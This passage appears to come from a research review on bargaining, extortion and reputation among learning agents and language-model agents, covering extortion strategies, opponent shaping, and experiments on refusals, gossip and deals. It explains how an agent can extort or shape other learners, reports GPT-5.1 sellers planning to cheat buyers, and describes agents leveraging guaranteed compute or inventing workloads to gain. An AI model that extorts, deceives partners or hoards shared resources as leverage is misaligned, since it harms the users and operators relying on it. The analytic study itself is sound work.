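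The result changes when people know they are playing a machine and have time to learn. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, divided 256 students among eight groups, varying the strategy, the number of rounds and whether participants knew that the opponent was a computer. In 500-round games where participants knew, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous program 2.26. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 percent in the first hundred rounds to 76 percent in the last hundred. When participants knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. The generous program did better whenever participants did not know, even over 500 rounds.

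People who know their opponent is a program may resist less, either because they don't expect refusing to change what it does or because an unequal result offends them less. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their design does not separate it from the first. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners are also harder to discipline when they earn a bonus for outscoring their partners.

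### Threatening to reward someone else

An extortioner can also threaten one player by offering to reward another. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) analyses an extortioner who demands a fee from one player and threatens, if refused, to pay another player to do something that hurts the first.

For example, suppose Bob normally chooses an action that gives Alice 6 and himself 3. His alternative would give Alice 1 and himself 2. An extortioner tells Alice to pay 4, or it will give Bob 2 whenever he chooses the alternative. If Alice refuses, Bob switches because he then gets 4 instead of 3, and Alice gets 1. If she pays, she keeps 2. So she pays, Bob keeps his normal action, and the extortioner never gives him the reward. Any promised reward above 1 would work, and the extortioner could demand anything below 5.

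The threat is not credible by itself, because once Alice has refused, the extortioner would rather keep its money than pay Bob. Ramírez and colleagues therefore assume that the promise is binding, for instance through a smart contract. Their analysis covers games played once by people or programs that reason correctly. Against a learner in a repeated game, the extortioner could do without the contract and pay Bob each time Alice refused, until she learned to pay the fee.

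### Shaping how the other side learns

Bully and the extortion strategies are fixed rules that a designer worked out in advance. With opponent shaping, an agent instead learns to choose actions for their effect on what the other agent learns. An early method is LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner estimates how a small change in its behaviour would affect its payoff if the other agent stayed the same, whereas a LOLA learner estimates the effect after the other agent's next learning step.

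The mini-ultimatum game with offers of 5 and 2 shows what difference this makes. Let x be the chance that the proposer offers 5 and y the chance that the responder refuses 2. Their average payoffs are

proposer: 5x + 8(1 − x)(1 − y),

responder: 5x + 2(1 − x)(1 − y).

Suppose that x and y both start at one half. For an ordinary responder, raising y lowers its payoff at a rate of 1, so it learns to refuse less. But raising y makes the high offer more attractive to the proposer, who gains 8y − 3 per unit of x. If the proposer moves x by η times that gain, the responder's payoff after the proposer's step changes at a rate of 34η − 1 as y rises. Refusing more therefore raises the responder's payoff whenever η is above about 0.03, because it teaches the proposer to make the high offer more often.

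The proposer can use the method too, teaching the responder to accept by making low offers. A proposer who plans for one learning step by the responder therefore gains from raising x only at the rate 1 − 16η, and prefers to cut its offers once η is above about 0.06. The responder can therefore teach slower learners than the proposer can, which fits the earlier finding that the proposer loses more from a refusal.

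LOLA has a weakness when both sides use it, because each wrongly assumes the other is an ordinary learner. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) divide later methods into two groups. Some still calculate the other side's learning step, which requires knowing its learning rule. Others treat many of the opponent's learning steps as one long game and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find what earns the most reward over the whole game. The second approach doesn't need the opponent's rule, but it requires one agent to learn slowly while the other learns fast. By 2025, researchers had applied both approaches to agents built on large language models.

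### When two extortioners learn to cooperate

Weis and colleagues avoid assigning these roles by using agents that learn at two speeds. Within a game, an agent can adapt to what has happened so far without any change to its network, which is called in-context learning. Between games, training changes the network. An agent can therefore be a follower within each game while training gradually turns it into a leader.

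The agents were small neural networks that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the other player lost 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed players, which cooperated with a randomly chosen probability for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents did not know which kind of player they faced, so they had to work it out from its moves.

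Under these conditions, agents trained by either of two methods learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if there were no fixed players or if they knew from the start what kind of player they faced. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depended on having to identify and adapt to a partner during the game.

The researchers then tested the suspected cause in stages. They first trained an agent only against the fixed players, and it learned to find a good reply to each of them within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. The extortioner earned about 0.9 per round with one training method and about 1.25 with the other. Only the second figure is above the payoff from mutual cooperation, so with the first method the extortioner got a larger share of the total but did no better than it would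 have by cooperating.

Finally, the researchers trained two extortioners against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating, and both moved towards cooperation, first within games and then through training. This cooperation was unstable with the training method that had produced the stronger extortioner, and some pairs later returned to defection.

The stages support the proposed explanation well for the prisoner's dilemma, but that game helps because an extortioner has to cooperate some of the time to give its partner a reason to cooperate. Two extortioners therefore push each other towards the outcome that is best for both together. In bargaining over a fixed sum, anything one side demands comes out of the other's share. In the mini-ultimatum example, if both players use LOLA with η = 0.1, the responder starts refusing more while the proposer starts offering less, so more offers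 fail at first. Once the responder refuses more than about 78 percent of low offers, the proposer gains by raising its offers again, whatever it was offering before, and the pair ends up at the even split. If the responder had no such threat and only the proposer planned ahead, the same method would lead to low offers.

Shaping therefore tends to lead to cooperation when both agents can shape each other and each can benefit from the other's cooperation, and to exploitation when only one agent can shape the other, as with Bully and the frozen agent.

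### Extortion without a stated threat

An agent that learns from rewards can be extorted even if nobody tells it what they want, which is called implicit extortion. Suppose another agent wants a payment of 3 every round. Whenever the learner doesn't pay, the other agent makes it lose 5, and loses 10 itself in doing so. The learner does better by 2 in rounds when it pays, so it learns to pay.

The extortioner loses a lot by punishing at the beginning, when the learner rarely pays. It can avoid most of this loss by starting with rewards. If it returns 5 for every 3 it receives, the learner does better by 2 when it pays than when it doesn't. Once payment has become a habit, the extortioner can gradually replace the reward with punishment while keeping this difference at 2. A learner that compares only the results of its actions will still find that paying is better.

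After that, the extortioner has to punish only when the learner experiments. If the learner withholds payment in 10 percent of rounds, the extortioner earns 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 per round. The learner could defend itself by experimenting more. Extortion becomes unprofitable if the learner withholds payment in more than 3/13 of rounds, or about 23 percent, but few systems that do useful work could act at random that often.

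A better defence is to hold out until the extortioner gives up. By refusing, the learner loses 2 more per round than by paying, but it saves 3 per round once the demands stop. A responder who is offered 2 and hopes for 5 faces the same trade-off, so at δ = 0.9 holding out is worthwhile for up to eight rounds. But a learner has to experience the demands stopping before it can learn this, and it never will if it gives in after two or three losses. Its habit of giving in may also attract new extortioners, but too much later for ordinary reward learning to connect the two.

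A designer could instead build in a dislike of giving in, similar to the one that led Hilbe and colleagues' participants to punish extortioners. The agent would then refuse automatically, giving an extortioner that learns from its own results a reason to demand less. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can promote fairness and cooperation in this way. But such an agent must first recognise extortion. If a machine breaks down whenever nobody services it, refusing to pay for the service only causes more breakdowns, because the machine does not adapt to refusal. The agent has to judge whether the losses would stop if it were known to refuse, which it can't learn from its own rewards.

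The Effective Altruism Foundation, a non-profit, describes another defence in its research agenda on conflict between AI systems. The target adopts a "surrogate goal", something it doesn't really value but treats as valuable when someone threatens it. If the surrogate is slightly easier to threaten than the target's actual goal, an extortioner should threaten the surrogate, and carrying out the threat then does no real harm.

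The proposal limits the damage when threats fail, but it doesn't stop the payments. The target must give in to threats against the surrogate about as often as before, or the extortioner will go back to threatening the real goal. In the example above, the learner would still pay 3 in most rounds. The extortioner must also believe that the target cares about the surrogate, and the foundation lists how to make this credible as an unsolved problem.

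### Misreporting goals to one's own agent

Many people will bargain through agents that someone else designed. They may have no control over how those agents learn, but they can still choose what goal to give them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users whose agents minimise regret, like the no-regret bargainers described earlier. Each user reports a goal, and the agents then play many rounds on the users' behalf. An honest report may not be best, because although the agent will learn a good reply to whatever the others do, its own behaviour affects what they do.

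In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. If both users report this cost honestly, each earns 1/36. If one reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces more and the rival's agent learns to produce less. The first user's profit rises to 1/32, while the rival's falls to 1/64. When both users choose their best misreports, both report a cost of 2/5 and earn 1/50 each, 28 percent less than if both had been honest.

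Misreporting does not always hurt the users as a group. Kolumbus and Nisan give another game in which both users misreport and both do better than with honest reports. In games resembling matching pennies, where the users' interests are opposed, either user can gain by being the only one to misreport, but if both misreport, their payoffs are the same as with honest reports.

In the ultimatum game, a misreport can turn an empty threat into one that the agent is willing to carry out. Suppose a responder's user reports that any share below 5 is worth −1. The agent then values accepting an offer of 2 at −1 and refusing it at 0, so no amount of experience will teach it to accept. A proposer's agent whose own user reports honestly will learn to offer 5. The responder's user has in effect created a committed type without being one. But the proposer's user can do the same by reporting that giving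 away more than 2 is worse than no deal. If both users misreport, their agents act on those reports and every round ends with nothing for either side.

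## How do language-model agents handle rejection, threats and reputation?

An agent built on a large language model chooses its actions by producing text. Unlike the learners described so far, which start with little more than payoffs and a rule for adjusting to them, it starts with habits learned from a large amount of human writing, including reports of ultimatum game experiments and advice on how to haggle. It may therefore reject a low offer in the first round, before it has learned anything from playing the game.

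A language-model agent can adapt within a conversation because the program that runs it adds earlier offers and answers to the text the model reads before each choice. This adaptation lasts only while the model is shown that record, so an agent that gave in after ten fruitless refusals will start its next negotiation as firmly as it started the last one, unless the program includes the old record. Developers can also train the agent further on the results of bargaining, which changes the model itself. This is closer to how a Q-learning responder learns, because its estimates carry over from one game to the next.

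In a one-round game, a language model has no earlier rounds to adapt to, so its play reflects only its habits, whereas play in a repeated game reflects both habits and adaptation. A one-round game can't show whether those habits come from human text or from the tuning that companies do afterwards.

### Refusals in the repeated ultimatum game

In an early experiment, *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023) paired GPT-4 agents for five rounds of the ultimatum game, dividing 100 dollars in each. Guo asked every agent to pretend to be a human who cared about payoffs, strategy and either fairness or selfishness. The agents kept their roles and saw all earlier offers and answers. Each of the four pairings played 100 games.

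| Proposer, responder | Average offer | Change after acceptance | Change after refusal | Refusals after a raise | Refusals after a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | $28.55 | −$3.68 | +$6.24 | 0% | 7.7% |
| Selfish, fair | $30.94 | −$3.05 | +$4.93 | 3.6% | 36.6% |
| Fair, selfish | $38.83 | −$1.61 | +$4.00 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Fair, fair | $40.28 | −$0.82 | +$7.59 | 1.9% | 16.4% |

The size of the offers depended mostly on the instructions, since replacing "fairness concern" with "selfishness" lowered a proposer's average offer by almost 10 dollars. Offers changed from round to round because proposers adapted. Proposers did not know which kind of responder they faced, yet they offered selfish responders about 2 dollars less, presumably because those responders had accepted more of their earlier offers. The 4-dollar rise in the third row is weak evidence because it comes from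 only three refusals.

About half of all refusals came in the third round, and only one came in the last. The agents wrote a short explanation before each choice, and Guo used GPT-4 to sort the explanations by content. In all 72 third-round refusals, the agents said they hoped for better offers later, and in about 80 percent they mentioned that offers had been falling. Among responders who accepted 30 dollars or less in the last two rounds, about 80 percent mentioned that few rounds remained. This suggests that the agents refused in order to teach the proposer to make better offers, even when their instructions mentioned fairness.

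Responders probably lost money when they refused offers in order to teach proposers to offer more. When a selfish proposer faced a fair responder, the next offer was about 8 dollars higher after a refusal than after an acceptance. If that difference lasted, refusing in the third round would bring an extra 16 dollars over the two remaining rounds. Offers in this pairing averaged 31 dollars, so a responder who refused typically gave up more than it could recover. The agents' strategic-sounding explanations are poor evidence that the strategy was good, or even that the stated reason caused the choice.

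Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, ran a longer version of the ultimatum game with 300 pairs of agents. The billion agents in the title belong to a simulation of how opinions spread. Each agent in the game played a person whose profile came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. In a single round, the average offer was 41 out of 100, and responders refused low offers much more often than high ones. Those refusals show a habit that the model had before the game and that resembles human behaviour.

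Over ten rounds with the same partner, the average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9. The refusal rate rose through the middle rounds to 19.0 percent in round 7, then fell to about 2 percent by the end. Guan and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with repeated experiments on people. The resemblance is loose, because human proposers in Avrahami and colleagues' 100-round experiment moved towards even splits.

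Guo's figures may explain why the refusals did not stop offers from falling. Guo's selfish proposers raised an offer by 4.93 after a refusal and cut it by 3.05 after an acceptance, so their average offer would stay level only if responders refused about 38 percent of offers. Fair proposers made smaller cuts and larger raises, so a refusal rate of about 10 percent would be enough. Guan and colleagues' responders refused at most 19 percent of offers in any round, which was too few to stop the decline if the proposers reacted like Guo's selfish ones.

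The drop in refusals after round 7 looks like responders giving up a threat that had failed, but it could equally be an effect of the game nearing its end. An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the end of the game uncertain, or by comparing responders whose proposers had conceded with those whose proposers had not. The averages for all 300 pairs do not separate these groups.

### Newer models with selfish instructions

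The agents in both experiments were playing human characters. Newer models behave quite differently when told only to earn as many points as possible. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with this instruction in the prisoner's dilemma and three games with a similar conflict between individual and joint gains. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the small Qwen3-30B, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

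In CoopEval's single-round games, the five newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half of the time, and it too mostly defected in one of the games. The human-like generosity of Guo's agents may therefore depend on the role they were playing, the age of the model, or both. CoopEval has no ultimatum game, so it doesn't show whether the newer models would accept a low offer in a single round.

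Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that agents could gain by cooperating. In the repeated version, the same two agents kept playing each other, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. In the reputation version, agents met a new partner each time and saw that partner's recent record. A fuller reputation version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved towards others. The table gives average payoffs across all four games, on a scale from 0 percent when everyone defects to 100 percent when everyone cooperates.

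| Rules | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round | 7% |
| Same partner every round | 59% |
| New partners, with their records | 32% |
| New partners, with fuller records | 23% |

The averages vary considerably between games, but repetition performed much better than reputation. Theory does not explain such a large gap. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition and the fuller form of reputation can both sustain complete cooperation as a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue, and their settings met that condition.

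Part of the problem was that the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. A bad record did have consequences, since the models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2. Each action stays on the record for three rounds, and each further round has an 80 percent chance of happening. A cooperative act therefore recovers the lost point only if it makes each of the next three partners about 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate.

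The comparison with partners who had no record is hard to interpret because all players lack a record in the first round and have one afterwards. Cooperation may have declined for some other reason, such as poor results with earlier partners. Adding new players halfway through the experiment could separate the effect of the record from the effect of time.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round. In the reputation version, the models cooperated less when that chance was higher, even though a good record is then more valuable. They also cooperated less when they had more history to consider, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long records badly. In the repeated version, neither change made much difference.

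All of this behavior comes from habit and adaptation within a conversation. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population whose users gradually switch to the models that earn more. With repeated play, the average payoff rose from 59 to 99 percent. The language models learned nothing in this process, which works like the imitation models described earlier.

### When gossip makes cooperation pay

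Reputation worked much better in a game where agents could comment on each other. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one agent in each pair, the donor, decided whether to pay a cost so that the other, the recipient, would receive a larger benefit. The two then swapped roles and moved on to new partners. No pair met twice, so a donor could get its money back only from a different agent. In the gossip condition, the recipient posted a public message about what the donor had done, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

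The next table shows how often agents helped when the game had no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

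Zhu and colleagues classify the first four as reasoning models and the rest as chat models. They ran each condition only five times, and the lower figures in the last column vary widely between runs.

The reasoning models responded to incentives roughly as theory predicts. Suppose that helping lowers an agent's payoff by *c*, being helped raises it by *b*, and an agent who refuses to help never receives help again. An agent who helps now loses *c* but can expect *b* in the next round, so helping is worthwhile when the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose with the discount factor, especially among the reasoning models. When the game had a known last round, these models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as backward induction suggests, but some of the chat models still helped.

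In Zhu and colleagues' study, cooperation rose with the value of the future, but in the reputation version of CoopEval it fell. The two studies differ in their games, their models and how they present a reputation, so the contrast has several possible causes, including wording. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or 0 and left its meaning open, cooperation fell sharply. Even after the agents had learned that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models did worse than with full gossip. Wording may matter because agents given a list of past moves, as in CoopEval, must each decide what a good player would have done, whereas a message of blame gives every reader the same answer.

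The threat in this game is also easier to carry out than a threat to reject an offer, because a donor who refuses to help a known defector keeps the payoff it would have given up by helping. The gossip results show that language-model agents will withhold a favour from a recipient with a bad reputation, but not that they would give up their own payoff to punish one.

### Buyers who do not walk away

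A bad reputation deters cheating only if someone acts on it. Suppose a seller gains G by cheating a customer whose future business is worth V, and cheating lowers the chance of keeping that customer by d. Cheating is then unprofitable only when dV is greater than G. If customers return whatever happens, d is zero, and even a perfectly accurate record of the seller's behavior won't deter cheating.

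In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) found a market close to this extreme. GPT-5.1 played all four buyers and all four sellers in a repair game. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be large or small, and only the sellers could tell which. A thorough repair cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and fixed only small problems. A successful repair was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. Sellers set their own prices and could charge for a thorough repair after doing a cheap one.

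The market ran for 16 rounds. In the reputation condition, sellers kept the same label throughout, so a buyer could recognise one who had cheated before. In the other condition, the labels changed every round. Buyers never saw how a seller had treated anyone else.

Sellers told to maximise their own payoff planned to do the cheap repair almost every time, with or without reputation. A buyer who always gets the cheap repair at a price of *p* earns 5 − *p* on average, so buying beats staying out only when the price is below 3.4. These sellers nearly always planned to charge the higher price, which settled at around 4 to 6. Almost all the buyers still bought from the fourth round onwards, once prices had fallen from their initial level. They reacted to the fall in prices and gave little thought to what a seller would gain by cheating.

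Leaving would have been a powerful threat. If a seller charges 5 and will permanently lose a customer after one failed repair, then with two rounds left, fixing a large problem properly loses 1 now but keeps a customer worth an average of 4.5 over those rounds, for a total of 3.5. Cheating brings 3 and nothing afterwards. The seller therefore does better by being honest in each of the first fourteen rounds. Buyers who reasoned back from the known last round would not rely on this, and Erlei and Meub's theory predicts that reputation changes nothing. But the same theory predicts that buyers leave when prices are too high, and these buyers often stayed.

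Reputation had no consistent effect on buyers' earnings. With self-interested sellers, the four buyers earned a total of 55 over the whole game when they could recognise sellers and 160 when they could not. They would have earned about 102 by staying out. With sellers who had no stated goal, the buyers earned more when they could recognise sellers (184) than when they could not (103). These sellers also planned slightly fewer inadequate repairs when buyers could recognise them.

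The sellers' instructions mattered far more. Sellers told to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff, rarely left a large problem unfixed. Erlei and Meub tested only GPT-5.1, so the buyers' passivity could be specific to that model.

### Knowing who is obstructing a deal

Agents can also recognise a bad partner and still fail to use that knowledge. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate a series of 20 projects. A deal settled five issues, such as budget and location, and needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. If it voted against a deal, the other four all had to agree. Every project had at least one possible deal that all four would have preferred to no deal.

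The study by Sarker and colleagues, published in October 2026, comes closest of these experiments to testing holding out. They instructed some of the honest agents to be hard bargainers, who demand more than their fallback is worth and concede only when the others seem unlikely to offer more. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers and no information about trust, the hard bargainers voted against most proposals that would have left them better off than no deal.

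| Model (with reasoning) | Beneficial proposals refused by hard bargainers | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 47.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.9% | 41.5% |

The successful deals took more than 12 of the 15 available rounds on average. Refusing was part of the instructions, so these figures measure what happens when agents are told to bargain hard. Agents following such instructions can easily miss more than half of the available deals, at least with a saboteur in the group.

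In some conditions, the agents rated their trust in each of the others after each project and carried only these scores into the next negotiation. By the fifth project, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82 percent of their assessments. Yet the scores alone did not significantly raise the number of deals for either model. When Sarker and colleagues also explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting, the deal rate among Grok agents rose by up to 23 percentage points. The increase was smaller for Gemini agents, even though their scores were often more accurate.

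To test whether the explanation improved the scores or the agents' use of them, the researchers gave Grok agents the explanation along with scores that earlier agents had formed without it. In the setting with only one hard bargainer, this alone raised the share of negotiations ending in a deal by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. The explanation did not help when every score was the same, so the agents needed both informative scores and advice on how to use them. The agents adapted within a conversation, but this adaptation depended heavily on the instructions, and they would lose it if the program discarded the scores.

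Some of the failures happened because honest agents misunderstood the voting rule. They sometimes rejected a good deal because they expected the saboteur to reject it and thought it would fail anyway. The deal could still have passed with four votes, so their own rejections made it fail.

Depending on the condition, agents were 9 to 40 percentage points less likely to accept a beneficial deal from a proposer they distrusted than from one they trusted. This penalty could deter an ordinary bargainer but not the saboteur, because rejecting the saboteur's proposals served its goal. The other agents could protect themselves only by reaching an agreement without it.

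### Which results recur across models?

Two of these findings appear in more than one study. Agents that are told to be selfish and can't expect a reward for cooperating usually defect. Zhu and colleagues found this in reasoning models from 2025, and Tewolde and colleagues found it in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In both Guo's experiment with GPT-4 and Guan and colleagues' simulation, agents playing human characters offered well above the minimum in the ultimatum game and refused some low offers.

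Guo's result that proposers raise their offers after a refusal has less support. Guan and colleagues report averages for each round, which don't show how individual proposers reacted. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 24 games, including the ultimatum game. Its main results are composite scores for behaviour, reasoning and communication, and many different patterns of offers and refusals could produce a high behaviour score.

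None of these studies includes the most capable models of autumn 2026, though Sarker and colleagues tested two fairly recent small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With reasoning switched on, both reached a deal in about 95 percent of negotiations without trust scores, more than twice as often as the Grok agents. The stalemates between hard bargainers are therefore not common to all models, even under the same instructions.

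### Threats put into words

An agent that can write may announce a threat before having to act on it. A responder might say it will walk away from anything below 40, or a proposer might call an offer of 30 final. The experiments above show little about how agents treat such statements. Guo's players exchanged only offers and answers. Sarker and colleagues' agents gave public reasons for their votes, but the study does not compare announced threats with later actions.

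Guo's proposers usually offered more after a refusal, so similar agents might well improve an offer they had called final. But Guo's proposers never called an offer final, and a model might behave differently after doing so, if only because the claim is now part of its input. Testing this would require letting the proposer call an offer final, having the responder refuse it, and then allowing one more offer. A responder's threat to refuse anything below an announced minimum can be tested with an offer just below that minimum. If the responder accepts, the threat was a bluff, and the proposer's next offer to the same responder would show whether the proposer had taken the bluff into account.

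M3-BENCH has some of the tools for this, since it uses a language model to label the purpose of each message and measures how well agents' words match their actions. Its human participants were considerably more consistent than the models across behaviour, reasoning and communication, although the best models did as well or better on outcomes. If the models' inconsistency extends to threats, other agents would have good reason to ignore those threats.

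More is known about threats that agents cannot withdraw. In another part of CoopEval, agents proposed and then voted on plans for a mediator, a program that could act for any player that chose to use it. Under such a plan, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both use it, but defect for a player that uses it alone. The mediator carries out this threat automatically. With mediators, average payoffs rose 70 percent of the way from universal defection to full cooperation, compared with 59 percent with repetition. With binding contracts, under which agents paid each other for particular actions, payoffs rose 80 percent of the way.

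These arrangements do more than enforce threats, since a contract can also reward cooperation directly. Still, Tewolde and colleagues' results fit the human experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, in which computer-enforced minimum demands made agreement more likely. Tewolde and colleagues' results also depend on the model. GPT-4o earned only 24 percent with a mediator, while both versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned more than 85 percent.

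### Training an agent to refuse

All of these experiments on bargaining and reputation used models that had already been trained, so they cannot show what a language model would learn when its own threats fail. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* showed that training can teach smaller networks to refuse deals and so obtain better ones. Tewolde and colleagues mention work that trains language models to make more moral decisions, but object that this only helps if the companies or users who deploy an agent want it to behave that way.

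Some models would benefit from training in when to refuse. Sarker and colleagues found that 68 percent of GPT-5.4 Mini's agreements left at least one agent with less than its fallback when the model ran without reasoning, compared with 15 percent when it ran with reasoning. A penalty for accepting less than the fallback would address this mistake directly. But refusing such a deal is already the better choice at that moment, and an agent that learned to refuse it would still have no reason to refuse a poor deal that beats its fallback.

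Developers teaching an agent to hold out for more would have to count the deals it loses. In one of Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, an agent turned down a deal worth 77 in the hope of one worth 92. If its fallback was worth 60, accepting would have gained it 17, while holding out would have gained it 32 if it succeeded and nothing if the talks failed. Holding out would therefore have been worthwhile only if it had more than a 53 percent chance of success. A reward equal to the agent's gain over its fallback, with zero for no deal, would teach it to make this comparison. If developers rewarded only the quality of completed deals, failed talks would not lower the agent's reward, and it would learn to refuse almost everything short of the best terms.

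Even with the better reward, an agent would not learn deterrence if training treated each negotiation separately. Developers would have to add up rewards over many negotiations with the same partner, and that partner would have to remember refusals and respond to them. If training partners never improved their offers, the agent would learn to accept anything better than its fallback, and it might keep doing so with partners who would have offered more after a refusal.

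## What would these strategies look like when agents share compute or tasks?

Most of the experiments so far divided money or points, but AI agents that work side by side often have to divide processor time. The ultimatum game also applies to this setting, except that each side usually still gets something after a refusal.

### An ultimatum game over compute

Suppose two agents can use 100 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) per round if they agree on how to split them. If they don't agree, the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, gives each agent 20 hours and leaves the other 60 idle. Agent A proposes to keep 70 hours and give agent B 30.

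When B refuses, B loses 10 hours and A loses 50. If A would eventually move to an even split, B would gain 20 hours in every later round. By the inequality for repeated refusal, k refusals are then worthwhile for B when δᵏ > 1/3, so at δ = 0.9 B can refuse up to ten times. Holding out is worthwhile for A for at most four rounds, because in each one it gives up the 30 hours it would get from an even split to keep 20 more hours in every later round.

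The agents are bargaining over only 60 hours, since the other 40 are guaranteed. If the scheduler guaranteed each agent 45 hours, only 10 would be left to bargain over, and B would refuse an offer of 30 even in a single round. An offer of about 46.7 hours would give B the same sixth of the gain as before, and it would again be worth refusing up to ten times in the hope of getting 50. But if B succeeded, it would gain only 3.3 extra hours per round instead of 20. A higher guarantee therefore reduces what a threat can win, even if it doesn't reduce the number of refusals worth making.

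| Guaranteed hours (A, B) | Hours idle after a refusal | Range of B's possible share | Split that divides the gain equally (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100 | 0–100 | 50, 50 |
| 20, 20 | 60 | 20–80 | 50, 50 |
| 45, 45 | 10 | 45–55 | 50, 50 |
| 40, 20 | 40 | 20–60 | 60, 40 |
| 20, 40 | 40 | 40–80 | 40, 60 |

An operator who raises one agent's guarantee also strengthens that agent's bargaining position. High guarantees can be a problem when needs vary, because an agent that has 45 guaranteed hours but needs only 10 can demand something in return for releasing the other 35.

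### Deadlines and outside suppliers

A deadline leaves less time for a better offer to make up for earlier refusals. Suppose extra hours are useful to B for only n more rounds, and B values those rounds equally. If B refuses k times, it loses 10k hours and then gains 20(n − k), so refusing is worthwhile only when k is less than 2n/3. With twelve useful rounds left, B can refuse up to seven times and still gain overall, but with three left it can refuse only once. B is weaker still if it needs 30 hours now to finish a job that would be worthless later. The fallback of 20 hours is then no use, and B loses the whole job if it refuses.

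An outside supplier has the opposite effect. If B can get 40 hours elsewhere whenever talks with A fail, it will refuse an offer of 30 even in a single round, so A has to offer at least 40. B needs no reputation for this. *Hierarchical Server Architecture for Agentic Science* (2026) describes a system in which going elsewhere is part of the normal procedure. A user's request goes to several computing clusters, an agent for each cluster returns a proposal, and a selection algorithm picks one.

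Delay can also benefit one side, for example if A keeps using the machines until the talks end. *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations* (Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 1991) analyses this case for agents that take turns making offers and know each other's preferences. If the waiting agent can leave, the two still agree in the first or second round, on terms close to what the waiting agent could get by leaving. *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints* (Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin, 1995) extends the approach to agents with incomplete information and again finds agreement without delay. These agents follow equilibrium strategies that their designers supply, so the results don't show what agents would learn by trial and error.

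*Game Theory Examples* (Christensen, 2002) mentions a harsher threat. A NASA robot and a European Space Agency robot on Mars need the same resource, and the robot waiting for it might destroy it.

### Dividing tasks

Agents can also bargain over work. Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, describes a classification by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin that includes "task-oriented domains", in which agents reallocate their tasks so that everyone benefits. Without a deal, each agent does its own original tasks, so the value of a deal to an agent is the amount of work it saves that agent.

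Suppose two agents both need the same two datasets cleaned. One dataset takes 9 hours and the other takes 3, so each agent would need 12 hours alone. A proposes that B clean the large dataset while A cleans the small one, and that they share the results. This saves A 9 hours and B only 3. If similar work comes up every round and B's refusals would lead A to take turns with the large dataset, B would then save an average of 6 hours per round. Refusing k times to get that arrangement is worthwhile for B if δᵏ > 1/2, where δ is B's discount factor per round. At δ = 0.9, B can refuse up to six times and still come out ahead.

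B could also lie about its workload. Suppose B claims that it needs an extension of the small dataset, which would take whoever cleans that dataset another 10 hours. A won't accept 13 hours of work when it can do its own in 12. Both then seem to gain only if A takes the large dataset, and B actually spends just 3 hours on the small one. B gains more by inventing the task than by taking turns, and it never has to refuse anything.

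In Kraus and Wilkenfeld's main example, one agent has paint, the other has a brush, and they must divide the work of painting a wall. If the agent that makes the first offer has discount factor δ₁ and the other has δ₂, the first agent's share of the work is

δ₂(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

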